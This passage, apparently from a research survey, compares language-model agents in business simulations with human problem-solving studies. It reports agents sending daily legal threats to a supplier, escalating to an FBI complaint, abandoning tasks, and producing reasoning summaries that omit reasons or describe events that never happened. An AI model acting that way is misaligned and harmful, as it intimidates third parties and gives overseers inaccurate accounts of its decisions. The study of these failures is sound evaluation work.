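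Individual games show both kinds of mistake. In the game where its skill was 0.26, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed congestion building at the port in week 16 and skipped its next sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it again ordered nothing by sea because "I already have a very large pipeline". The 104 units in that pipeline were stuck behind the congestion it had noticed earlier. It had no stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week. It gave too much weight to goods on order, the opposite of the mistake agents made in the beer game.

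DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in goods and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way. After the canal reopened, the company still had to pay for the extra stock, and the agent's skill for that game was −1.45.

*STOCKTAKE* attributes the models' poor results to their actions, not their perception. This is only partly convincing, because naming a problem is a small part of understanding it. Sonnet identified the port congestion but seems to have expected it to clear soon. The Bayesian policy has the simulation's true parameters, including the 85% chance that congestion lasts another week, while the agent gets only a description in words. An agent could therefore diagnose the congestion correctly and still order badly because it doesn't know how long congestion usually lasts.

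The detection rate is also generous because it ignores false alarms, so an agent that complained about every process every week would score 100%. But neither point explains how an agent that reads the signs can do worse than a rule that ignores them. Giving the agent the true probabilities in half the games would show how much of the remaining gap comes from not knowing them.

### A business that reacts to its buyer

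The shocks in *STOCKTAKE* happen whatever the agent does. That November, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduced SMB Bench, in which the agent can cause its own problems. The agent spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler, which sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. Each morning starts a new conversation, and the agent's notebook is the only thing it has written that carries over.

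The agent can search the business records, order from suppliers and switch on protection for any account. If goods for a protected account are missing the next morning, the program buys them at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The final score is the change in the value of the business, including stock that can still be sold and an allowance for customers who have cut their orders.

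The agent's earlier decisions also distort the records it learns from. If a product sells 9 kilograms on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 18 kilograms, but the records show only 9. An agent that orders 9 the next day will run out again and see the same low figure.

Each of six businesses has three matched versions that look identical to the agent on the first morning. In the normal version, accounts keep ordering whatever happens. In the customer-loss version, they order less after receiving incomplete deliveries, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short cost the wholesaler two thirds of an account's orders. The supplier-shock version adds a further problem, because the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable for orders placed from day 21. (Bansal and colleagues kept only hidden mechanisms that did measurable damage to a buyer who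 ignored them.)

Three reference policies provide a scale:

- The fixed buying rule estimates demand from the last 14 days, corrects for empty shelves, and orders enough to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. It never changes its method, and it earned $6,412 on average.
- The scripted expert follows wholesalers' own practices, such as combining orders to save delivery fees and protecting all accounts from the first day. It uses only information the agent can see, and it earned $10,795.
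- The perfect-foresight solver knows the future and earned $16,923.

The solver knows the future and an agent cannot, so the gap between them reflects both the agent's ignorance of the future and its bad decisions. The scripted expert is a fairer comparison, although its designers already knew the domain.

Sixteen models played each of the 18 tasks three times, giving 859 valid runs after five failures. Only three models beat the fixed buying rule on average, and every model trailed the scripted expert by more than $3,000. The lowest average was GPT-6 Luna's loss of $8,667. The averages also hide large differences between the normal versions and the changed ones, meaning customer loss and supplier shock together:

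| Buyer | All tasks | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |

Almost all of Claude Fable 5.2's advantage over the rule came from normal quarters, while almost all of GPT-6 Astra's came from changed ones. In a test with only normal quarters, Fable 5.2 would have ranked well ahead of Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have looked nearly as good as the rule.

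A good result in a changed quarter doesn't prove that the agent noticed the change. By day 14, Gemini 4 Carbon had protected every account in the customer-loss version, but it had done the same in the normal version, where there was no customer loss to notice. Its caution suited the changed world but didn't depend on detecting customer loss.

To look for later adaptation, Bansal and colleagues measured how much each model increased its protection between day 14 and the end. No model showed a clearly larger increase in the customer-loss version than in the normal version, where customers didn't react. Claude Fable 5.1 raised the protected share of its account business from 23% to 37% in the customer-loss version, but it raised the share from 13% to 39% in the normal version, so the first increase is not good evidence that it learned from losing customers. Fable 5.2's share rose by 26 percentage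 points when customers reacted and 5 when they didn't, but its runs varied so much that this difference could be chance.

### From the notebook to the order

A closer study of nine of the models looked for the knowing-doing gap in their notes and reasoning. It covered 323 quarters in which accounts reacted to incomplete deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In 12 of the 323 (3.7%), it both wrote this and protected all six accounts within three days.

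Agents acted fully and promptly in only about one in six of the runs where they made the connection. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted in time. But the 3.7% figure overstates the problem, because an agent that protects everyone early has little customer loss to notice. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had protected 93.5% of its account business by day 14 in the customer-loss version.

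Most of the 323 runs never recorded the diagnosis, whereas the agents in *STOCKTAKE* named nearly every problem. This is probably because *STOCKTAKE*'s instructions describe all six hidden processes, so the agent only has to recognise which one is causing trouble. In SMB Bench, the agent has to work out from its own records whether customers are reacting to it. Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand for falling orders on day 33 of one run and didn't switch on protection until day 71. A better link between diagnosis and action wouldn't have helped, because the agent hadn't found the cause.

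In one Gemini 4 Argon run, the agent recognised the problem and acted on it. It protected two accounts on day 2 and left four unprotected. On day 10 it compared them and saw that orders from the unprotected accounts had roughly halved, while the other two had kept ordering as before. It protected the remaining four that morning. Protecting only some accounts at first had given it a controlled comparison, whether or not it intended one.

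The gap between recognising a problem and acting on it is easier to see in ordinary restocking. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which an agent wrote a numerical demand forecast for a product, and in 107 of them (78.7%) the agent stocked less than 60% of what it had forecast. After broccoli had sold out on seven consecutive days, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a "modest increase" in its forecast, but broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

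Stocking less than the forecast may be reasonable, because vegetables spoil and cash spent on broccoli isn't available for tomatoes. To find out whether caution had helped, Bansal and colleagues took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should stock more after a bad week. The agents had raised their orders in only 8 of them. Bansal and colleagues then restored the earlier state, placed the orders recommended in the notes, and ran the quarter again.

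The noted orders increased the final value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, which is a lot for a business in which a competent buyer keeps about 3% of sales as profit. The replays cover only two models and only weeks in which shelves had been empty at least a quarter of the time, so they don't show that every cautious order was wrong. But all nine models bought 5% to 42% less than the fixed buying rule, and runs that bought less generally earned less.

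### Training an agent to follow through

Bansal and colleagues also tried to improve an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, but two early attempts failed. Rewarding a model for single decisions about restocking onions improved those decisions but lowered profit over 90 days, because products share delivery fees, storage and cash. Training a related model to copy the best runs, from records that contained the actions but not the reasoning behind them, made it crash in 17 of 24 trials, mostly because it produced badly formed tool calls.

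The third method started from mornings saved between days 60 and 85 of earlier runs. The program restored one of these mornings and let the model play to the end of the quarter four times, with the same random events each time. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its profit beat that of the original run, and 0 otherwise. Training then made the decisions in successful attempts more likely, and gave a success more weight when the other three attempts had failed.

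A simple reward like this avoids a problem with using profit in dollars. With profit as the reward, a crash counted as a loss of about $65,000, so if one of the four attempts crashed, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even when they had all done worse than the original run.

The test used a business that had played no part in training. Over 12 quarters each, the trained model lost $4,495 on average and the untrained one lost $5,984. The trained model therefore did $1,489 better, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true effect of training could plausibly be anywhere from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better. On another business, used during development, the trained model earned $859 less than the untrained one when only completed quarters were counted, a difference that could also be due to chance.

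Training had a clearer effect on behaviour. The trained model cancelled customer protection 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. In its worst quarter, the untrained model misread a normal onion order as a sign that protection wasn't worth the price and switched protection off 31 times in two days. Customers received 441 kilograms less than they had ordered, and the quarter ended with a loss of $13,913.

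The model recognised that empty shelves hide demand in 84.7% of cases before training and 85.6% after. This is consistent with training having improved the model's actions but not its understanding. But both models had instructions to protect every account from the first day, a rule the researchers had worked out from earlier runs. The experiment therefore shows that training can make an agent follow a good instruction more consistently, which is easier than acting on its own diagnosis.

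Steadier protection was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases at the local market, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 in the same business. About 90% of that spending went on goods that a wholesale supplier had offered on credit in time. The model had instructions to keep stocks of quickly discounted products small, which probably left it short each morning. Protecting customers was the right response to customer loss, but doing so profitably also required larger and earlier orders.

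### What notes reveal about causes

All of these studies rely on what agents write. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people's accounts of their own thinking are usable evidence if researchers can explain how the accounts were produced. The same is true of agents' written records, which may include raw reasoning, a summary of it or notes for later use.

Most companies that sell access to models return only summaries of the models' reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found 91 decisions for which the notebooks of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra included a reason for holding back an order but the summaries did not. DeepSeek's unsummarised reasoning explained such decisions in 43 of 45 cases. About 0.35% of the summaries also described events that never happened. An evaluator who had only the summaries might have concluded that Sol and Astra held back orders for no reason.

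Missing notes are just as easy to misread. The SMB Bench notebook rejects entries over 4,000 bytes, and Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite its whole notebook at once. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving anything. An empty notebook in such a run reflects a problem with saving notes, so it is weak evidence of what the agent understood on a given morning.

An agent's notes can be wrong about the world or unrelated to its evidence. In both the normal and customer-loss versions of the same business, Grok 4.7 concluded that shortfalls don't reduce future orders and decided that "local cover will remain off until demand destruction is observed". The conclusion was true in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version orders from unprotected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume, and the agent's notes on the last day still listed customers'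 sensitivity as unverified. Either set of notes would have looked reasonable alone, and only comparing the two versions showed that the agent wasn't responding to what was happening.

A correct note followed by the right action doesn't prove that one caused the other. An agent might write that it's protecting customers because their orders fell, when it would have protected them anyway. Having to write a rationale can also change behaviour, as talking aloud did in the 1984 experiments for people who had received an explanation. An evaluator can check for this by running some games without requiring one.

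An evaluator can edit the notebook, which is an advantage over human testimony. SMB Bench can restore any morning exactly, so an evaluator could delete the sentence linking falling orders to shortfalls, leave everything else unchanged, and let the agent continue many times. If the agent protects its customers less often without the sentence, the note influenced its decision. If nothing changes, the agent either worked out the link again from the records or was acting for some other reason. Giving the notebook to a different model would show whether the notes contain enough to run the business, and would be equivalent to the partner test that Shanks and St. John suggested for people.

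## Losing control over a long run

An agent that relies on a wrong notebook entry for months can ruin a business, though a wrong entry made on the last day of a run does little harm. People also lose control gradually, and the classic study of how this happens used Lohhausen, the simulated town with more than 2,000 variables.

### The mayors of Lohhausen

Dörner describes the study in *The Logic of Failure*. Forty-eight students with no experience of running a town each governed Lohhausen as mayor for ten simulated years. The town has a few thousand residents, and its main employer is a town-owned watch factory. The students could set taxes, run the factory, build housing and change almost anything else. An experimenter answered their questions about the town and entered their orders into the computer.

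The mayors had to make the town prosper. No single number measures prosperity, so Dörner's team combined several measures, including the residents' satisfaction, the town's finances, unemployment and the housing shortage. The team also recorded what the mayors asked, decided and said while thinking aloud, to compare how successful and unsuccessful mayors worked.

The successful mayors made more decisions. They asked more often why something was happening, and they stayed on one topic longer. Both groups came up with about the same number of hypotheses, for example about what higher taxes would do. But the successful mayors tested theirs, while the unsuccessful ones tended to treat a plausible idea as a fact.

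Dörner and Funke name two abilities that predicted success: staying calm in a difficult situation, and switching easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. Intelligence test scores didn't predict success, though later researchers disputed this result.

The study didn't randomly assign mayors to stay calm or test their hypotheses, so it can't show that these habits made the town do better. The town's problems probably also caused some of the mayors' bad habits. A mayor whose factory is losing money while residents complain about housing has more reason to lose composure and jump between problems.

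### How people lose control

Dörner and Funke cite a list of seven common failures in complex situations, one of which is acting directly on current feedback. In a simple example from *The Logic of Failure*, players had to keep a supermarket's cold store at 4°C by turning a dial after the automatic control had failed. The temperature responded only after a delay, so players who found the room too warm turned the dial, saw no change and turned it further. The room then became much too cold, and they made the same mistake in the other direction.

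Some players of the cold store also showed another failure on the list, insufficient control of hypotheses. They decided that odd and even numbers on the dial had different effects, and kept using this theory although they could have tested it in a few turns. Dörner calls decisions that nobody follows up "ballistic", because a cannonball can't be steered once fired.

Jumping between topics is called "thematic vagabonding". It was common among the unsuccessful mayors of Lohhausen, who would take up one of the town's problems, run into difficulty and move on to another without solving either. The opposite is to retreat into one small area. A mayor who can't rescue the factory may spend hours on a minor matter at the school, where each decision has a visible result. The list covers this narrowing under selective information gathering and selective decision making.

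The "emergency reaction" combines several of these failures. According to Dörner and Funke, people overwhelmed by a complex system reflect less on their actions, act faster, take more risks and break more rules. They also form more sweeping explanations and test them less. The twelve players who governed Tanaland, an East African region, asked fewer questions and reflected less from one session to the next, while making more decisions. This fits an emergency reaction, but the players may also have needed fewer questions because they had learned how the region worked.

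Dörner explains much of this behaviour as people protecting their sense of competence. A mayor who never asks whether a measure worked doesn't have to find out that it failed, and solving small problems at the school brings successes that the factory doesn't. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of what people did and said. An experiment that Dörner and Funke cite tested the idea more directly by giving people goals worded to create positive feelings, and found no effect on how well they handled a complex problem.

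### The vending machine and the FBI

The best-known agent breakdowns come from a much simpler world, the first version of the vending machine test, which Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe in *Vending-Bench*. The agent also starts with $500. It pays a daily fee of $2 and directs a second agent that stocks the machine. A run lasts at most 2,000 messages. The main agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of its history, but it can save unlimited notes.

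Each model ran five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, including unsold stock. A person who had never seen the task reached $844 in five hours of play, which covered 67 simulated days. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent treated the goods as delivered that morning, though they sometimes came later in the day. When the agent told its helper to stock the machine, the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent responded as if there were a crisis.

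In its worst run, Sonnet also misread the rules, treating ten days without sales as the condition for business failure instead of ten days without paying the fee. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. When the daily $2 charge continued, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The program kept prompting it to continue, and it replied that the business was dead.

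Other models failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from one collapse after it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine.

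### Longer runs in 2026

Later simulations last longer and give agents more to manage. The year-long Vending-Bench 2 adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and suppliers that go out of business. In CEO-BENCH, agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, and results are available for 16 models with three runs each.

In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs an online shop that holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop immediately buys it from a supplier but gets the customer's money only some time after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive later. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan and a deposit of 1,000, can offer up to 50 of 98,843 real products at a time, and can act every 12 hours for a simulated year. Each of eight models ran three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. The ReAct harness is a minimal loop, and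 the Hermes harness adds memory, planning, code and reusable skills.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 100,000 yuan and up to four shops for a year. The agent has to buy stock in advance and bargain with suppliers, about a quarter of whom are frauds. Eighteen models ran five times each. When an agent's history passes 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest part, but the agent can keep 20 notes.

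| Simulation | Best agent result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, $16,484 on average | Strong human strategy, estimated at $63,000 |
| CEO-BENCH | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million in its best run | Fixed rule, $15.8 million |
| MerchantBench | Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, 59,460 yuan on average | Three people, 217,610 yuan on average; fixed rule, 24,480 yuan |
| E-Commerce Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,431,425 yuan on average | Starting money, 100,000 yuan |

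These comparisons differ in strength. The $63,000 figure, reported by Epoch AI, is Andon Labs' estimate, not a human player's result. In MerchantBench, three people with no experience of online selling ran the shop, and the best agent configuration reached 27.3% of their average. The sample is small, but the gap is large. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and harness beat the fixed rule, which checked the shop daily and filled empty places from a market report.

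The fixed rule in CEO-BENCH had an advantage over the agents because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it in the simulation and kept the best, whereas the agents had to learn about the company as they ran it. Still, only three of the 16 models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Results also varied greatly between runs of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

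A fifth simulation, RetailBench, covers 180 days in a supermarket. Fan and colleagues say its reference policy has privileged information, and Shi and colleagues report that the simulation tests whether agents gather evidence, act on it and follow up later. The unsuccessful mayors of Lohhausen often skipped these steps.

Vending-Bench 2 has the most recent scores. 新智元 reports that by mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra, which averaged $15,515. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Sol had averaged $14,428 over six runs in September. Andon Labs also found that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, so the collapses of early 2025 are no longer typical of the best agents.

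A new model can still do poorly over the year without collapsing. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it missed wholesale discounts because it placed only small orders, and that it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained weakly. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks only partly explains the result.

### Agents that stop acting

Shi and colleagues measured how persistently agents worked by finding the 30-day stretch in which each agent used the fewest of its chances to act. The three people used every chance throughout the year, but Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct used only 11% in its least active stretch. Its remaining actions shifted from running the shop toward reacting to suppliers' problems. Checks on suppliers rose from 14% to 34% of these actions, and it did little to find new products or change prices.

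One Kimi K2.6 agent concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, although it could still have taken useful steps. It then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act.

But inactivity alone is a poor measure of failure. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most of any configuration with Hermes while using only 22% of its chances in its least active stretch. GPT-5.6 Sol became less active with Hermes than with ReAct and made more money. With ReAct, it used over 99% of its chances and made nearly as many tool calls as the people, yet ended with less than a fifth of their assets.

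The people seem to have done better than the agents partly because they changed what they sold. As their cash grew, they moved to more expensive products, and when an expensive product sold badly, they went back to cheaper ones that sold in larger numbers. They also followed the seasons better. Several agents kept to the same price range all year, which might have made sense when they had 2,000 yuan but didn't later.

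CEO-BENCH shows similar differences between models. Early in the run, Claude Opus 4.7 switched to cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely and built up a reserve, then became more passive and had no customers by the middle of the run. Claude Fable 5 was still revising its plans near the end.

An agent may have a good reason to wind a company down, because only the cash on day 500 counts. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420 of its best run and still finished second. Losing every customer halfway through is harder to defend, since the company could have earned more in the remaining months. An evaluator could tell the two apart by saving the company's state when the agent becomes passive and letting a reference policy run it from there.

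### Delayed feedback that agents don't use

Supplier fraud in E-Commerce Bench is a good test of whether agents learn from late evidence. Some suppliers look honest during negotiations and then deliver too few goods or defective ones. The agent isn't told which supplier is behind a bad batch, but it can trace goods in its warehouse to their suppliers with a tool that takes ten simulated minutes to use.

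Agents often went back to the same fraudulent suppliers. Of their 1,141 agreements with such suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18% of its purchasing budget on fraudulent suppliers but still made the most money, partly because they usually delivered most of the goods.

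Agents also failed to learn from prices they had already obtained. Fan and colleagues took every repeat order of the same product from the same honest supplier and compared its price with the lowest the agent had paid so far. They then shuffled each agent's own prices into random order and made the same comparison. An agent that builds on its best deals should overpay less than the shuffled version. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash did. (Fan and several colleagues work for the team that makes Qwen.)

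In MerchantBench, some agents responded well to late evidence and others did not. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced refunds and complaints to a particular product and replaced it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left such products on sale. The human participants also looked for a similar product from another source, so that they kept the customers who wanted it.

Delayed feedback can also cause trouble at the start of a run. E-Commerce Bench holds customers' payments for nine days, after which the agent has to withdraw them to its bank account. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had reached them. Across all 90 runs, agents had a negative bank balance on 177 mornings, and on 66 of those mornings enough money to cover it was already available to withdraw.

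These early failures are a reason to be careful about assuming that agents simply get worse over time. Fan and colleagues looked for a collapse late in the year and found only partial support, because growth slowed after the first quarter but then stayed flat. More than half of the runs had their lowest bank balance in January. A final score of zero could therefore come from an agent that did badly from the start or from one that managed well for months before failing.

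### False beliefs in memory

Memory lets an agent use what it learned months ago, but it also preserves mistakes. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to those that remained. In the simulation, each product attracts its own customers, so removing one only loses its sales. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A shop with three products sells little, and an agent with this belief could easily take low sales as a sign that it should remove another product.

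The agent could easily have tested this belief by removing a few products and comparing sales of the others before and after, much as the successful mayors of Lohhausen tested their ideas about taxes.

In another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in the shop, although 83 days remained, and corrected the mistake only when the simulation continued past day 285. The belief about weak products had no such date to disprove it and lasted for most of the year.

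### Similar behaviour, different causes

An agent that reduces its shop to three products resembles a mayor who retreats to the school. Sonnet's emails to the FBI, in which it gave a sweeping explanation and acted hastily, resemble an emergency reaction even more closely. But they are weak evidence that anything like stress caused the breakdown, because Sonnet learned to write from human text, which includes many accounts of failing businesses and desperate managers. Once its own record contained words like "urgent" and "critical", it was likely to continue in the same way.

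Backlund and Petersson tested the most obvious possible cause of this loss of control, which is that the agent runs out of room for its history. They compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day on which it stopped selling. Sonnet stopped on average 51 days after its window was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the two dates were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.167). Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows.

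These results make it unlikely that a full context window explains the breakdowns, at least in models from early 2025. Forgetting could still do harm, because losing one important fact, such as the date of an order, can matter more than how full the window is. In E-Commerce Bench, about a third of searches for products and suppliers repeated one from earlier in the same run, and only 2.1% of tool calls used the notes. Fan and colleagues suggest that deleted history and unused notes may both explain why agents didn't learn to get better prices, but their data can't separate their effects.

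Backlund and Petersson also varied the financial pressure on GPT-4o mini. Removing the daily fee didn't increase sales, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. If the threat of bankruptcy had caused the breakdowns, removing the fee should have helped. This is the closest these studies come to a stress test, but it covers one weak model with five runs per setting, and a fee is only one source of pressure.

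The harness has a clearer effect. When Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from their own harness to Claude Code and Codex, two programs made for software work, and changed nothing else, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the programs' built-in instructions, written for coding, made the models more passive. There is no comparable explanation for why a mayor gives up.

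In MerchantBench, agents finished with 53% more on average when they used Hermes instead of ReAct. But Hermes adds memory, planning, code and skills together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better memory. Training may also teach agents to be cautious or to consider a task finished too early, but none of these studies compared versions of a model that differed only in training.

The length of a run matters less than it may seem. Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-BENCH to 50 days, and still no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. A new company might not be able to recover its costs in 50 days, so the result would be more informative alongside a reference policy's result for the same period. In another test, they removed the competitor that keeps raising customers' expectations, and the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of an agent's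 apparent decline over time may therefore come from keeping a fixed strategy while the market changes.

No one has tested whether false notes cause the long declines in MerchantBench. The Opus 4.8 case describes only one run, and the shop might have shrunk without the note. The resemblance between agents and the mayors of Lohhausen also rests only on descriptions, because no one has given both the same town and measured how often they change topics or check their decisions.

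MerchantBench comes closest to such a comparison, and its people and agents mostly behaved differently. The three people stayed active all year, kept nearly 50 products on sale and adapted as their cash grew. They may have been unusually diligent, or an online shop may overwhelm people less than a town with 2,000 variables. Testing the same agents and a larger group of people in a harder version of the shop would show whether people narrow their attention and stop checking results when the agents do.

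## The dispute over what human scores measure

The three people who ran the MerchantBench shop earned far more than any agent, but their scores don't show why. They may have reasoned better, known more about shops or tried harder. Psychologists have argued about how to interpret such scores since the Lohhausen study, in which intelligence tests didn't predict who would govern a simulated town well.

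### A separate ability or a noisy score

Dörner and other early researchers spoke mockingly of "test intelligence". Unlike a simulated town, an intelligence test item stays the same while a person thinks about it, contains all the necessary information and has one right answer. When correlations between scores on the two kinds of task were near zero, these researchers inferred that managing complex systems takes a separate ability, which Dörner called operative intelligence.

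Süß and Kretzschmar object that a correlation near zero isn't enough to support this inference. It suggests that the simulation score reflects something other than intelligence, but this could be luck. Researchers would also have to show that people who do well in one simulation tend to do well in others, and that their scores predict success outside the laboratory, but the early researchers had shown neither.

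Critics also called a single run of a single simulation "one-item testing". A Tailorshop player who misunderstands the price of shirts in the first month may need half the year to recover, so one mistake can affect the whole result.

Vague goals also make scores doubtful. A mayor told to make the town prosper may concentrate on jobs, succeed, and still get a low score because the researchers' formula gives more weight to the town's finances.

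### How noise lowers a correlation

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't due to chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often estimate it by giving the same people two equivalent tests and correlating the results. Low reliability shrinks correlations by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second test)

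In Süß and Kretzschmar's data, students ran two versions of the Tailorshop with different starting conditions, and their results correlated at 0.67. Their reasoning scores correlated at 0.90 with their scores a year earlier. These two correlations serve as the reliabilities of one run and of the reasoning test. If the true correlation between reasoning and running the factory were 0.50, a study with one run per person would on average find a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.67 × 0.90) = 0.39.

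A second run helps a little. The standard formula for combining two equally reliable runs gives 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80. The last two rows of this table show what would happen with much noisier simulations:

| Reliability of the simulation score | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (two Tailorshop runs combined) | 0.42 |
| 0.67 (one Tailorshop run) | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 |
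| 0.10 | 0.15 |

Noise alone would therefore produce a correlation near zero only if the scores were almost pure chance. But noise combined with a small sample can hide a moderate relationship. With 48 people, the number who governed Lohhausen, an expected correlation of 0.26 could easily come out anywhere between zero and 0.5.

Combining many studies reduces the sampling problem. Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance. Intelligence therefore statistically accounts for about 19% of the differences in performance (the square of the correlation). This contradicts the early claim of no connection but leaves most of the differences unexplained.

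The average correlation was 0.58 for minimal complex systems such as MicroDYN and 0.34 for realistic simulations such as the Tailorshop. Süß and Kretzschmar attribute the gap partly to the higher reliability of the minimal systems and partly to the different demands the two types make. If the minimal systems had a reliability of 0.90 and the realistic ones 0.67, then by the formula the difference in reliability would lower a correlation of 0.58 to roughly 0.50. The remaining drop to 0.34 would need another cause, unless most realistic simulations are much less reliable than the Tailorshop.

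### Reasoning and prior knowledge

Süß and Kretzschmar's two studies suggest that prior knowledge is one such cause. In the first, 137 Berlin high school students took a long intelligence test in 1990 and then ran the Tailorshop twice. Before the runs, they took a test of general economics and one on the Tailorshop itself. In the Tailorshop test, they had to identify, for example, which variables affect each other and which of six sets of decisions would best empty the storeroom the next month.

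The students' results in the factory correlated at 0.34 with reasoning but only 0.22 with general intelligence. The general score also included memory and speed at simple tasks, which were almost unrelated to running the factory, so averaging them with reasoning weakened the correlation. Some earlier studies may have found little connection between intelligence and performance because they used a general score too.

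Knowledge was a better predictor of later performance, with a correlation of 0.51 for scores on the Tailorshop test and 0.36 for scores in general economics. Once Süß and Kretzschmar took knowledge into account, reasoning had no clear direct effect. Students who reasoned well seem to have done better mainly because they knew more about the factory before they started.

They could have known more for two reasons. They might have learned more economics over the years, or they might have worked out more about the Tailorshop from the instructions and practice. The second seems more likely, because reasoning had a correlation of 0.46 with knowledge of the Tailorshop but only 0.21 with knowledge of economics. (All the students had also explored an earlier version a year before, so they weren't complete beginners.)

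These results differ from those of the sugar factory experiments, in which people who controlled the system better tended to do worse on questions about it. Süß and Kretzschmar think a realistic business encourages people to form explicit hypotheses, while the sugar factory leads them to use trial and error.

The second study had 152 participants, all university students in Magdeburg. Those who completed the simulation managed a forestry company for 50 simulated months. The simulation, FSYS, has 85 variables and uses invented names for trees, pests and fertilisers so that knowing about real forests doesn't help. As intended, knowledge of forestry had no reliable connection with performance (a correlation of 0.16). Reasoning again had a correlation of 0.34 with performance. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, had a correlation of 0.32 but added almost nothing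 to a prediction based on reasoning.

Knowledge of FSYS itself correlated at 0.51 with performance, as in the Tailorshop. But the students took this test only after managing the forests, so good managers may have learned more while doing so. The first study is better evidence that knowledge helps.

Süß and Kretzschmar then asked whether performance in realistic simulations reflects a separate ability. They require such an ability to be stable over time, show up in different tasks, differ from known abilities and improve predictions of something that matters. Tailorshop scores a year apart correlated at 0.49, and intelligence and prior knowledge explained all of the stable part. In another study, students' scores in the Tailorshop, a power plant simulation and a large business simulation correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38, and intelligence explained nearly all of what the three scores shared.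 Süß and Kretzschmar concluded that there isn't enough evidence for a separate ability, although simulation scores may still help predict job performance.

### The case for many small systems

Samuel Greiff and Romain Martin (2014) drew a different lesson from similar evidence. *What you see is what you (don't) get* cites an earlier study by Süß in which performance in three large simulations was moderately correlated. The correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero once Süß controlled for prior knowledge and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Greiff and Martin conclude, in deliberately provocative terms, that the Tailorshop requires "nothing but fluid intelligence and inductive reasoning" and some knowledge of how companies work. They suspect that very large simulations also force people to guess.

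Small systems avoid several of these problems. Their labels give no clues about how the variables are connected, so someone with a business degree has no advantage. Each item starts afresh, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. An item takes about five minutes, and a person can therefore complete ten or more in a session, which makes the total score reliable.

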